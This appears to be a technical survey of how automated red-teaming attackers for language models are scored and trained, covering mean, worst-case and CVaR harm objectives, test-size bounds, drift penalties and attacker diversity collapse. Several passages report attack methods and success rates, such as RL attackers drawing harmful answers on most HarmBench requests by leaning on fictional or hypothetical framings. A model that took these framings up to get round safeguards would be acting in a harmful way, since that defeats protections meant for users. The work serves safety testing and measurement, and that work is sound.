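# Average-case, worst-case and tail-risk objectives for automated adversarial testing of language models

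## What an automated attacker is asked to maximise

Automated adversarial testing, or automated red teaming, uses one AI system to search for inputs that make another misbehave. Most of the systems tested are language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Developers run the tests before release, hoping to fix the problems they find.

Automated adversarial testing grew out of manual work. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get chatbots to say harmful things and collected 38,961 attempts. About 50 of those workers produced some 80% of the attempts, so the search mostly covered what a few dozen people thought to try. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, instead used a language model to write the questions and a classifier to evaluate the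 answers. This arrangement is now routine. Anthropic launched an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025, and has used it in the alignment assessment (its check for tendencies such as deception) of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The designer of an automated attacker has to choose what its search maximises. The objective can be the average harm of the target model's answers, the harm of the single worst answer, or some measure of the worst few percent, which lies between the two. An attacker that does well on one of these objectives can do badly on the others.

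### One round of the loop

Automated testing involves three programs. The attacker writes an input, the target (the model under test) answers it, and the judge scores the answer for harm, with higher scores meaning worse answers. Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, as both attacker and target. As the attacker, it was given the opening of a list ("List of questions to ask someone: 1.") and continued it. As the target, it was given a prompt that made it behave as a chatbot. The judge was a smaller model that they had trained to detect offensive replies.

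One question an automated attacker generated was "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Suppose the chatbot replies that it would slip into a cinema without a ticket. The judge reads the question and reply together and gives them a score of, say, 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. How this score is used depends on the kind of attacker. The simplest kind doesn't learn from it. It writes half a million questions, and the researchers keep the ones with high scores. With reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical reward), the score is the reward, so if 0.2 is higher than the other scores in the batch, training makes the attacker slightly more likely to ask about invisibility again. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a recent attacker that learns this way, with a language model as the judge.

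Judges differ widely in how much they report. According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version of Petri, the attacker and target converse for up to 30 turns, and the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, with a written justification for each. The judge in *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) has only two possible outputs, "safe" and "unsafe". This difference matters because some objectives make no sense without graded scores.

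### Mean, maximum and tail

The attacker draws each input $x$ from a distribution $q$, which training can change. The target then draws its answer $y$ from $p(\cdot\mid x)$, a distribution the attacker cannot alter. Each pair of input and answer has a harm score $h(x,y)$.

**Expected harm** is the average score over the attacker's inputs and the target's answers:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\; y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\,[h(x,y)]$$

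Summed harm over a fixed number of tests is this average times a constant, so maximising either gives the same attacker. Perez and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning attackers on a version of this objective. If the attacker can choose any $q$, it does best by always asking the one question whose answers are most harmful on average. The objective then becomes $\max_x \mathbb{E}_y[h(x,y)]$, which is essentially how Diao and colleagues define the goal of red teaming. To discourage the attacker from settling on a single question, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from its original way of writing. "Average" harm here is therefore an average over the questions the attacker chooses, not the questions users ask.

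**The worst single output** is

$$\max_{x,\,y} \; h(x,y)$$

over every input and every answer that the target could give. There is no probability anywhere in that line. An answer that would turn up once in a billion tries counts for as much as one that turns up every time. Nobody can check every answer, so in practice a developer knows only the highest score so far, and the true maximum may be higher.

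**A tail measure** needs one more choice, the tail fraction $\alpha$, for example the worst 1% of cases. The attacker can then maximise either a quantile $Q_\alpha$ or a tail mean $M_\alpha$:

$$Q_\alpha=\min\{t:\Pr[h(x,y)>t]\le\alpha\},\qquad M_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}Q_u\,du$$

The quantile is the harm level that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases exceed. The tail mean $M_\alpha$ is the average harm within the worst fraction $\alpha$. People in finance call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and often prefer it to the quantile for its consistency. $M_\alpha$ equals the plain mean when $\alpha=1$ and approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero.

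Real projects combine these objectives. Ganguli and colleagues used a model to score harmfulness throughout each conversation, took the maximum score from each, and averaged those maximums across conversations. They also plotted the full distribution of the maximums, which a reader needs in order to see the tail. When Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models and 111 scenarios, it published mean scores to compare the models and used the tool to pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to read.

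### Three places where a tail can lie

The word "tail" covers three different things in this literature, and a number for one of them says little about the others.

Harm can vary in severity. Slipping into a cinema is a mild answer to the question about invisibility, and a plan to empty a bank vault is a worse one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of tail by estimating the probability that a graded score reaches a given threshold, and then raising the threshold. One of its scores is the length of the answer, because very long answers increase computing costs.

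Most prompts never draw a bad reply, and a few draw one nearly every time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes each prompt by its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Because this probability is continuous, it can rank two prompts even when neither has produced the behaviour so far.

The same prompt can also get different answers, because a model normally picks its words with some randomness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

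A binary judge does not record how severe a failure is. Angell and colleagues' judge scored answers on five levels from 0 to 1, and they counted an answer as harmful from 0.75 upwards, so a 0.75 was treated the same as a 1 and a 0.5 was not counted. Binary scores also remove most of the differences between the three objectives. If the failure rate is $r$, the mean is $r$, the tail mean $M_\alpha$ is $r/\alpha$, capped at 1, and the maximum is 1 if any failure is possible. The mean and tail mean therefore depend only on $r$, and the maximum shows only whether $r$ is above zero.

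A binary judge can detect the other two tails if each prompt is sampled many times. Suppose that 1,000 prompts, answered once each, produce ten failures. Ten prompts might fail every time while the other 990 never fail, or every prompt might fail 1% of the time. Even a perfect judge cannot distinguish these cases from one answer per prompt, but a hundred answers per prompt would be enough. The distinction matters for repairs because engineers can work through a list of ten broken prompts, whereas with a uniform 1% failure rate they have no obvious place to start.

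Researchers often fix one source of variation to measure another. Eshra and colleagues had the target always choose its most likely next word, so each prompt had only one answer and all the variation came from the prompts. Angell and colleagues fixed the prompt and let the answers vary. Both report "tail" probabilities, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

### Searching and estimating

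*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) points out that pre-release tests usually have two goals. One is to stress the model in situations that will hardly ever occur, and the other is to learn how the model will misbehave in ordinary use, and how often. An attacker is useful for stressing the model, but its results can be badly misleading about how often misbehaviour will occur, as Perez and colleagues' own numbers illustrate.

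The untrained attacker drew an offensive reply with 3.7% of its half a million questions. After reinforcement learning with the weakest of the penalties on drift, the figure was over 40%. The chatbot and the judge were the same, but the questions had changed, and 78% of them now contained the word "invisible". Each percentage describes the chatbot's behaviour on one set of questions. Gopher made up the first set and the second was very odd, so neither percentage is the chatbot's general failure rate.

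To turn that into a failure rate in use, a developer also needs the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that real users send. If one user question in 100,000 were of the invisibility kind, and 40% of those went wrong, that would add four bad replies per million questions. If such questions were a hundred times more common, it would add 400. The search supplies the 40% but not how common such questions are. Eshra and colleagues write that this kind of red teaming "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation" because it moves the sampling towards prompts that elicit bad replies.

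A search can prove that a failure exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", finding examples of bad behaviour without trying to quantify it. They mainly criticise comparisons of attack success rates (the share of harmful requests on which an attack works) where the rates count success in different ways or measure it badly. A single alarming transcript is useful whatever the average score, and Anthropic makes the same point about Petri's individual findings.

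One sampler can both search for failures and estimate how often they occur. If the tester knows how much more often the search produces each case than ordinary sampling would, they can reweight the results to correct for the difference. This is called importance sampling, and Angell and colleagues use it on the answers to a single prompt. But any estimate applies only to the distribution it was computed for. Eshra and colleagues use an artificial distribution, made by turning random points into strings of tokens (words and word fragments), and they warn readers not to treat the resulting probabilities as rates in deployment.

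### What a clean test proves

Small failure rates matter when a model receives many queries. At a million queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million per query happens once a day on average. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers but equate that average with the probability of at least one failure. If the queries are independent, that probability is $1-1/e$, or about 63%, on any given day, so a day without a failure is only weak evidence that the failure rate is lower.

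Ruling out a rare failure takes many tests. If the true failure rate is $p$, then $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p\approx 3/n$. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%, so zero failures in $n$ tests means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

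*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a perfect score on AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts, bounds the failure rate at 0.57%. At a million queries a day, that bound allows up to about 5,700 failures daily. Lowering it to one in a million would take around three million clean tests. Typical evaluation sets hold only hundreds or thousands of prompts, so Jones and colleagues try to forecast from small samples instead.

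Even this bound assumes independent tests, and benchmark prompts often come in families of near-paraphrases. Kaur calculates that families of ten with a correlation of only 0.1 between their members cut the effective number of tests by nearly half. The problem is worse with adaptive attackers. Kaur counts an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last answer, as having run one trial, so it is wrong to use the number of probes as $n$ in $3/n$. A second trial requires starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

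The bound also applies only to the kind of input tested. A model can pass every prompt in a benchmark and still fail constantly on requests that users make but the benchmark omits. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in deployment.

A developer with a fixed testing budget thus has to choose whether the attacker should target the mean, the maximum or the tail. Whichever it chooses, the attacker's successes will not measure how often the model fails, and a failed search will be only weak evidence that the model is safe. To learn which objective best reveals what goes wrong after release, developers need cases where they can compare the findings from before release with the record from afterwards.

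## Two models with the same average harm: what each risk measure says

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models. Model A causes a harm of size 1, such as a rude answer, in 1% of conversations. Model B causes a harm of size 1,000, such as advice that puts someone in hospital, in 0.001% of conversations, or one in 100,000. Neither causes any harm in the rest. At a million conversations a day, A causes 10,000 small harms and B causes ten large ones. The total harm is 10,000 a day for both models, an average of 0.01 per conversation.

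| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% quantile (α = 0.1%) | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1,000 |

B's 99.9% quantile is zero because only 0.001% of its conversations do any harm, well under the 0.1% that may exceed that quantile. It would still be zero if each of those conversations did a million units of harm. By this measure, A is worse than B, and B scores the same as a model that never does harm.

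CVaR, the average harm over the worst fraction α of conversations, reverses that ranking at α = 0.1%. In B's worst 0.1%, one conversation in a hundred causes harm of 1,000 and the rest cause none, so the average is 10. All of A's worst 0.1% cause harm of 1. When α is 1% or more, the tail includes all the harm either model does, so CVaR is the mean divided by α and the models tie. Below 1%, B's CVaR is higher, and the gap widens until α reaches 0.001%, where CVaR is 1 for A and 1,000 for B.

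Choosing CVaR therefore determines little without also choosing α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat α as a setting that a model's user can adjust. They recommend small values for uses such as medical or legal advice and larger ones for casual conversation, where too much caution makes a model less helpful. They object to the mean because very safe answers can offset harmful ones.

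The table gives true values, which a tester doesn't have. In a test of 1,000 conversations, A will fail about ten times, while B has a 99% chance of not failing at all. The worst 0.1% of 1,000 conversations is a single conversation, so the estimate of CVaR is the highest score. For B, that estimate will be 0 in 99% of tests and 1,000 in nearly all the others. The estimates average about 10, the correct value, but no single test will give a figure near 10. Eshra and colleagues say more generally that direct evaluation lacks the statistical resolution to measure rare, severe behaviour. A better risk measure doesn't fix this. To have a 95% chance of seeing B fail at least once, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations.

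### Calculating CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula for CVaR that doesn't require the quantile first. If $Z$ is the harm done in a random conversation, then

$$M_\alpha(Z)=\min_t\Big\{\,t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Raising the threshold $t$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by $\Pr[Z>t]/\alpha$ times that amount. This lowers the sum as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of conversations exceed $t$, so the minimum is at the quantile $Q_\alpha$. The minimum value is the quantile plus the average excess over it among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of conversations.

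For model B at α = 0.1%, the expression equals $10+0.99t$ for $t$ between 0 and 1,000. It is smallest at $t=0$, which gives a quantile of 0 and a CVaR of 10. For model A, it equals $10-9t$ up to $t=1$ and then rises, so the quantile and the CVaR are both 1. The expression is convex in $t$, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Liu and colleagues use a version of it to train a language model and its threshold together.

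The 1999 paper assumed that losses vary continuously, but harm scores usually don't. For example, 99.999% of model B's scores are zero. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the formula to such cases and warned about two shortcuts. One is to average all the scores at or above the quantile. B's quantile is 0, so this includes every conversation and gives 0.01 instead of 10. A's figure is still 1, which makes A look a hundred times worse than B, although B's correct figure is ten times A's. The other shortcut is to average only the scores strictly above the quantile, which gives B 1,000. The correct calculation averages exactly the worst 0.1% of scores, which for B means including 99 zeros for every score of 1,000.

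*SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm from language models, uses the first shortcut. Its main safety metric is CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts, which it defines as the average of all scores at or above the quantile. If nearly every prompt has a different score, the error is small because the shortcut miscounts only part of one prompt. If the judge can give only two or five scores, the error could be as large as it is for model B.

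### The four axioms

There are many ways to turn a distribution of harm into one number, and a list of requirements can narrow them down. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four for finance and called any measure that meets them coherent. In terms of harms $Z$ and $Z'$, a coherent measure $\rho$ satisfies:

- **Monotonicity:** if $Z\le Z'$ in every case, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$. A model that never does more harm than another isn't riskier.
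- **Translation:** $\rho(Z+c)=\rho(Z)+c$. Adding the same harm $c$ to every case adds $c$ to the risk.
- **Positive homogeneity:** $\rho(\lambda Z)=\lambda\rho(Z)$ for $\lambda\ge0$. Doubling every harm doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$. Combining two risks never produces more than their sum.

The mean satisfies all four, with equality in the last. The worst case does too, because the worst possible total can't exceed the sum of the two worst cases. CVaR is also coherent, as Rockafellar and Uryasev prove in the 2002 paper. The quantile is the only measure in the table that fails any of the four, and it fails only subadditivity.

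Two independent products show this. Each has a 0.9% chance of doing harm of 100 to a customer and otherwise does none. Each product's 99% quantile is 0, because the chance of any harm is below 1%. For a customer who uses both, the chance that at least one product does harm is $1-0.991^2$, or about 1.8%, and the chance that both do is under 0.01%. The 99% quantile of the combined harm is therefore 100, although the separate quantiles add up to 0. CVaR at α = 1% is 90 for each product and about 101 for the pair, well below the sum of the separate values, 180.

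A company that approves each product on its own 99% quantile can therefore have a range of products that together would fail the same test. A customer who uses twenty such products has about a 17% chance of coming to harm, even though each product's 99% quantile is zero. A developer could exploit this by splitting one risky product into several and reporting on each separately.

However, subadditivity concerns harms that are added together, and pooling prompts in a test set doesn't add their harms. If at most 1% of medical conversations and at most 1% of legal conversations exceed some harm level, then at most 1% of the pooled conversations exceed it too. The quantile's failure of subadditivity is therefore a poor reason to reject it when comparing two models on one set of prompts. A better reason is that the quantile ignores how severe the harms beyond it are, which Rockafellar and Uryasev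 call a "very serious shortcoming". The axioms also don't help to choose between the mean, CVaR and the worst case, since all three satisfy them.

### An adversary who can change the mix

CVaR has a second interpretation that is more useful for testing. Imagine an adversary who may change how common each conversation is, but may not make any of them more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as before. CVaR is the highest average harm that the adversary can achieve:

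$$M_\alpha(Z)=\max_w\big\{\mathbb{E}[wZ]\,:\,0\le w\le 1/\alpha,\;\mathbb{E}[w]=1\big\}$$

The weight $w$ is the factor by which a conversation becomes more or less common. The adversary does best by giving the maximum weight to the worst conversations until no weight is left. At that point it has covered exactly the worst fraction α, so the result is the average harm over that fraction.

When α = 1, the weights can't exceed 1, so the adversary can't change anything and the result is the mean. As α approaches zero, the limit disappears and the adversary can put all the weight on the worst conversation. At α = 0.1%, the adversary can make B's failures a thousand times more common, or 1% of all conversations, which raises the average harm to 10. Model A's average harm soon reaches 1 and can't go higher, because by then every conversation fails.

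This also explains why CVaR is coherent. For any fixed set of weights, the average harm of two combined risks is the sum of their averages, so an adversary who must choose one set of weights for both can't produce a higher total than two adversaries who choose separately. Artzner and colleagues showed that every coherent measure is the highest average over some set of scenarios, where each scenario is a set of weights. The mean uses one scenario, the worst case allows all of them, and CVaR allows those within the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty on drift, like the one Perez and colleagues put on their attacker, gives the entropic risk measure.

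A developer can use CVaR to bound the average harm after release. If no kind of conversation is more than 100 times as common in real use as it was in the test, the average harm in use can't exceed the CVaR at α = 1%. This bound uses the true CVaR of the test distribution, which the developer has to estimate, and assumes that the model behaves the same way in both settings. Like the bound from a clean test, it doesn't cover kinds of conversation that the test left out, because their frequency in the test was zero and any real use is more than 100 times that.

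An automated attacker does not have this limit, because it can repeat a rare question any number of times. Limiting it to a factor of $1/\alpha$ would require a reference distribution of prompts, and the choice of that distribution would matter as much as the choice of $\alpha$.

### When the judge only says yes or no

When a binary judge scores single conversations, the difference in severity between models A and B disappears, and CVaR reduces to $\min(1,\,p/\alpha)$, where $p$ is the failure rate. If $p$ is below α, the worst fraction α includes every failure, so CVaR ranks models in the same order as the mean. If $p$ is above α, that fraction contains only failures, so CVaR is always 1. At α = 1%, a model that fails 2% of the time and one that fails 50% of the time both get this maximum score. In this setting, CVaR therefore provides no information beyond the failure rate, and sometimes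 provides less.

CVaR becomes informative again if the tester samples each prompt many times and uses the prompt's failure rate as its score. Both models fail 1% of the time on average across 1,000 prompts. The first always fails on ten prompts and never on the rest, while the second fails 1% of the time on every prompt. There are three natural ways to calculate "CVaR at 1%" for them.

| The worst 1% of what? | Ten broken prompts | Every prompt fails 1% of the time |
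|---|---|---|
| All answers, pooled | 1 | 1 |
| Prompts, scored by failure rate | 1 | 0.01 |
| Answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 0.01 | 1 |

The second and third calculations rank the models in opposite orders. Both types are in use. *SHARP* takes the tail over prompts, while Liu and colleagues take it over the answers to each prompt and then average the results. A published CVaR is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know what the worst 1% was taken from.

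The right choice depends on what might change after release. Users can change which prompts a model receives, but they can't change the probability of a given answer to a prompt, except by asking again. If the mix of prompts might shift, the relevant version scores each prompt by its failure rate. It shows that the model with ten broken prompts could fail every time if those prompts became a hundred times more common, while the other model would still fail 1% of the time. The pooled version is also a valid upper bound, but it is very loose for the second model.

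### The case for the quantile

One argument for the quantile is that it is robust, meaning that a few extreme scores barely change it. Suppose model A's judge misreads one harmless conversation in 100,000 and gives it a score of 1,000. A's mean doubles to 0.02 and its CVaR at α = 0.1% rises from 1 to 11, but its 99.9% quantile stays at 1. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) describes a disagreement about this in finance. Some researchers prefer the quantile because it is robust, while others doubt that the usual statistical idea of robustness is suited to measuring risk.

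The doubters have a good point about language models, because a model that really did harm of 1,000 once in 100,000 conversations would produce the same scores as the faulty judge. Any measure that excludes the judge's mistake would also exclude the real harm. People can tell the two apart by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and with only ten per million conversations, they can read them all.

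The quantile depends only on how harms are ranked, so stretching the scale changes its units but not which model comes out worse, whereas the mean and CVaR depend on how much worse one harm is than another. A and B have the same mean only because someone decided that one large harm equals 1,000 small ones. If it equals 100, B becomes a milder model, C, whose mean is a tenth of A's and whose CVaR at α = 0.1% is 1, the same as A's. On a scale that stops at 10, B's mean would be a hundredth of A's. A scale from 1 to 10 therefore limits how much a catastrophe can count, even when a developer uses CVaR.

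The third argument concerns backtesting, which means checking a risk forecast against what later happened. A quantile forecast is easy to backtest. If the forecast is that at most 0.1% of conversations will exceed a harm of 1, the developer counts how many did. In a million conversations, 1,000 would be consistent with the forecast and 5,000 would not.

Comparing two forecasters is harder because the scoring method has to match the quantity they are forecasting. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and gave its true mean each day. Another always said 0.05 and had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Absolute error was the wrong score for this comparison because it rewards forecasts of the median. Squared error would have rewarded forecasts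 of the mean.

A quantity is *elicitable* if some scoring rule gives its best expected score only to the correct forecast. The mean is elicitable, and so is a quantile, using a rule that penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. Gneiting proved that CVaR is not elicitable.

Models A and C, which both have a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1%, show why. If a scoring rule for CVaR existed, a forecast of 1 would get the best expected score for both models. If each conversation were then sent to A or C at random, the expected score of any forecast would be the average of its scores for the two models, so 1 would still be the best forecast. But the true CVaR of the mixture is about 1.5. C's large harms are half as common in the mixture, but the rest of the worst 0.1% now consists of A's small harms instead of zeros. The rule would therefore give the best score to a wrong forecast, so it can't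 exist. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) points out that comparing errors therefore won't show which CVaR forecast is best, whatever error function people use.

Fissler and Ziegel proved that, under mild conditions, CVaR and the quantile are elicitable as a pair, although CVaR alone isn't. The counterexample doesn't work for the pair, because A and C have different quantiles (1 and 0) and so don't share a correct forecast. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) used this result to compare two forecasters. Each forecaster supplies both numbers, a joint rule scores them, and a standard statistical test checks whether the difference in average score could be due to chance. They distinguish this from traditional backtesting, which tests whether one set of estimates is correct rather than comparing two.

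Another approach is to test several quantiles at once. CVaR is an average of quantiles, so a few of them can approximate it, and *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) uses this idea to check CVaR indirectly. The method works better for smooth financial losses than for model B. B's failures occupy only the worst 0.001% of outcomes, so its quantiles at 0.1%, 0.075%, 0.05% and 0.025% are all zero, and a forecaster who said that B was harmless would pass the test.

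The difficulty of backtesting is a reason to publish a quantile alongside each CVaR forecast, not to abandon CVaR. For a model like B, the shortage of data is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a scoring rule. In a million conversations, the worst 0.1% is 1,000 conversations, so the estimate of B's CVaR equals the number of large harms among them. The expected number is ten, but chance would often make it seven or thirteen, even if the judge scored every conversation correctly.

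## Attackers trained on average harm

Attackers trained with reinforcement learning still largely follow the pattern Perez and colleagues set in 2022. The reward comes from the judge's score, and a penalty discourages the attacker from drifting far from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this training.

Even that first design didn't maximise a plain average of the judge's scores. The judge estimated the probability $r$ that the reply was offensive, and the attacker's reward was $-\log(1-r)$. Raising $r$ from 0.98 to 0.99 added as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.5, so the attacker gained most from replies with $r$ close to 1.

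Later designs usually reward the score itself. Write $H(x)$ for the average harm of the target's answers to prompt $x$, and $q_0$ for the distribution of prompts that the reference model would write. The attacker's objective is then

$$\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[H(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)\Big\},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{q(x)}{q_0(x)}\Big]$$

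The KL divergence is zero if the attacker writes exactly as the reference model does, and it grows as the attacker favours prompts that the reference model would rarely write. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) state their objective in this form in *Active Attacks*.

### What the drift penalty does to the average

With no penalty, an attacker does best by repeating the single worst prompt. To find what it does with a penalty, define a new distribution that favours harmful prompts exponentially:

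$$q^*(x)=\frac{q_0(x)\,e^{H(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_0}\big[e^{H(x)/\beta}\big]$$

Taking logarithms gives $H(x)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\big(q^*(x)/q_0(x)\big)$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $q_0$ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[H(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best attacker is $q^*$ and the best achievable value is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{q_0}[e^{H/\beta}]$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves a general version in much the same way, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered a result from control theory.

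This value is the entropic risk measure of harm under the reference model. For large $\beta$, it is approximately the mean harm plus the variance divided by $2\beta$. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) uses the same kind of expansion to explain how exponential objectives account for risk. As $\beta$ shrinks, the value approaches the harm of the worst prompt that the reference model could write.

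Suppose that one in 1,000 of the reference model's prompts always draws a harm of 1 and the others draw none.

| $\beta$ | Harmful prompt's share of the best attacker's output | Best achievable value |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0017 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | Over 99.99% | 0.65 |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the average harm of the attacker's prompts from 0.13 to 0.96, even though the target is unchanged. The penalty also had a large effect in experiments by Perez and colleagues. The attacker's questions were about as varied and difficult as human-written ones under the strongest penalty, but most were about being invisible under the weakest. The average harm from such an attacker is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $\beta$ and the reference model.

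The entropic measure also isn't coherent. If the harmful prompt in the table did twice as much harm, the value at $\beta=0.1$ would more than quadruple, from 0.31 to 1.31, which breaks positive homogeneity. It also breaks subadditivity, because the combined risk of two identical harms is more than twice the risk of one. The measure is still convex, meaning that the risk of a blend of two harms never exceeds the same blend of their risks, because it is the maximum, over all $q$, of expressions that are linear in harm. More generally, *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes every convex risk measure as a best-case or worst-case average with a penalty for moving away from a reference.

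The judge's scale therefore matters in practice. Scoring harm on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, with the same $\beta$, has the same effect on the attacker as cutting the penalty to a tenth.

The exponential applies only to differences between prompts, because $H(x)$ is already an average over the answers to each prompt. A prompt that draws harm of 100 once in 1,000 answers, and no harm otherwise, has the same $H$ as one that draws harm of 0.1 every time. Training therefore rewards the two prompts equally, even though a developer would probably much rather know about the first.

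### Why attackers repeat themselves

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Here the attacker writes several prompts for each harmful request, and each prompt's reward depends on how well it did compared with the others. Their best attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model that could converse for up to five turns, got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on 91% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, up from 60% before training.

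They then trained an attacker and a smaller target in alternation, so that each adapted to the other. The success rate of HarmBench attacks on the target fell from 18.8% to 4.7%, and that of attacks from another collection, WildJailbreak, fell from 85.9% to 21.2%. The rate for a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks fell proportionally less, from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that the attacker may have settled on a narrow set of framings, which gave the target little practice against anything else. Methods that kept the attacker's choice of words more random didn't solve the problem. One of them stabilised the randomness but left the attacker's main strategy unchanged.

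In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reproduced the narrowing in three runs that started from the same 14-billion-parameter model but attacked a different target. Training raised the success rate of the attacker's first attempt on test requests from 0–4% to 58–85%. It also made the attacks written for a given request 37% to 39% less varied, measured by the distance between numerical summaries of their text. Part of this drop came from attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar summaries. Among attacks of similar length, the drop was about 30%. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successful attacks used a fictional or hypothetical framing, but 63% of the successful attacks in the last three training batches did.

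A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested whether the attacker narrowed because the target kept learning to refuse its other attacks, and found that it narrowed even against a target that never changed. After 12 training updates, the attacker had lost half its spread against the unchanging target, compared with 11% against a target that was also learning. After 24 updates, both attackers had lost nearly half. Over the first 12 updates, attacks that resembled a previous success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than others. By the end, one four-word opening appeared in 80% to 92% of attacks on the unchanging target. Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to a reward that counts only success, but the study ran each condition only once and did not test a different reward.

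The objective alone doesn't seem to require so much narrowing. Tava's target always chose its most likely next word, so each prompt either always worked or never did. In that case, with a very weak drift penalty, $q^*$ is the reference model's successful prompts in their original proportions. Those prompts weren't especially narrow, since successful attacks in the first three updates of the original runs had 73% to 87% of the spread of all attacks. The trained attackers ended with only 60% to 64% of the untrained attacker's spread. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different requests, but it suggests that much of the collapse comes from how the attacker learns. It can't learn separately whether each of millions of prompts works, so it learns which features go with success, and the next examples it generates to learn from already favour those features.

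Yun and colleagues provide some support for this. One of their baselines, a GFlowNet, uses a different training method to match $q^*$ directly and can learn from both stored and new prompts. Its prompts should be as diverse as the objective allows, but they still converged on a few easy subjects, such as ways to find somebody's home address.

### Paying the attacker for variety

The usual remedy is to reward variety explicitly. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed such a reward, its attacker collapsed into repeating phrases like "would you would you". *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) writes the general objective as $J_E+\lambda J_I$, where $J_E$ is expected harm, $J_I$ is an expected bonus for novelty and $\lambda$ is the weight on that bonus. The bonus often depends on how different a prompt is from those the attacker has already tried. A separate constraint can limit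 gibberish.

A novelty bonus changes what the attacker maximises. With $\lambda=1$, a prompt with harm of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.5 beats one with harm of 0.9 and a bonus of 0.1. A prompt also scores lower when the attacker repeats it, so its score depends on what the attacker has already tried. Two attackers with different histories can therefore produce different final scores for the same target, so the final score is no longer a risk measure of the target.

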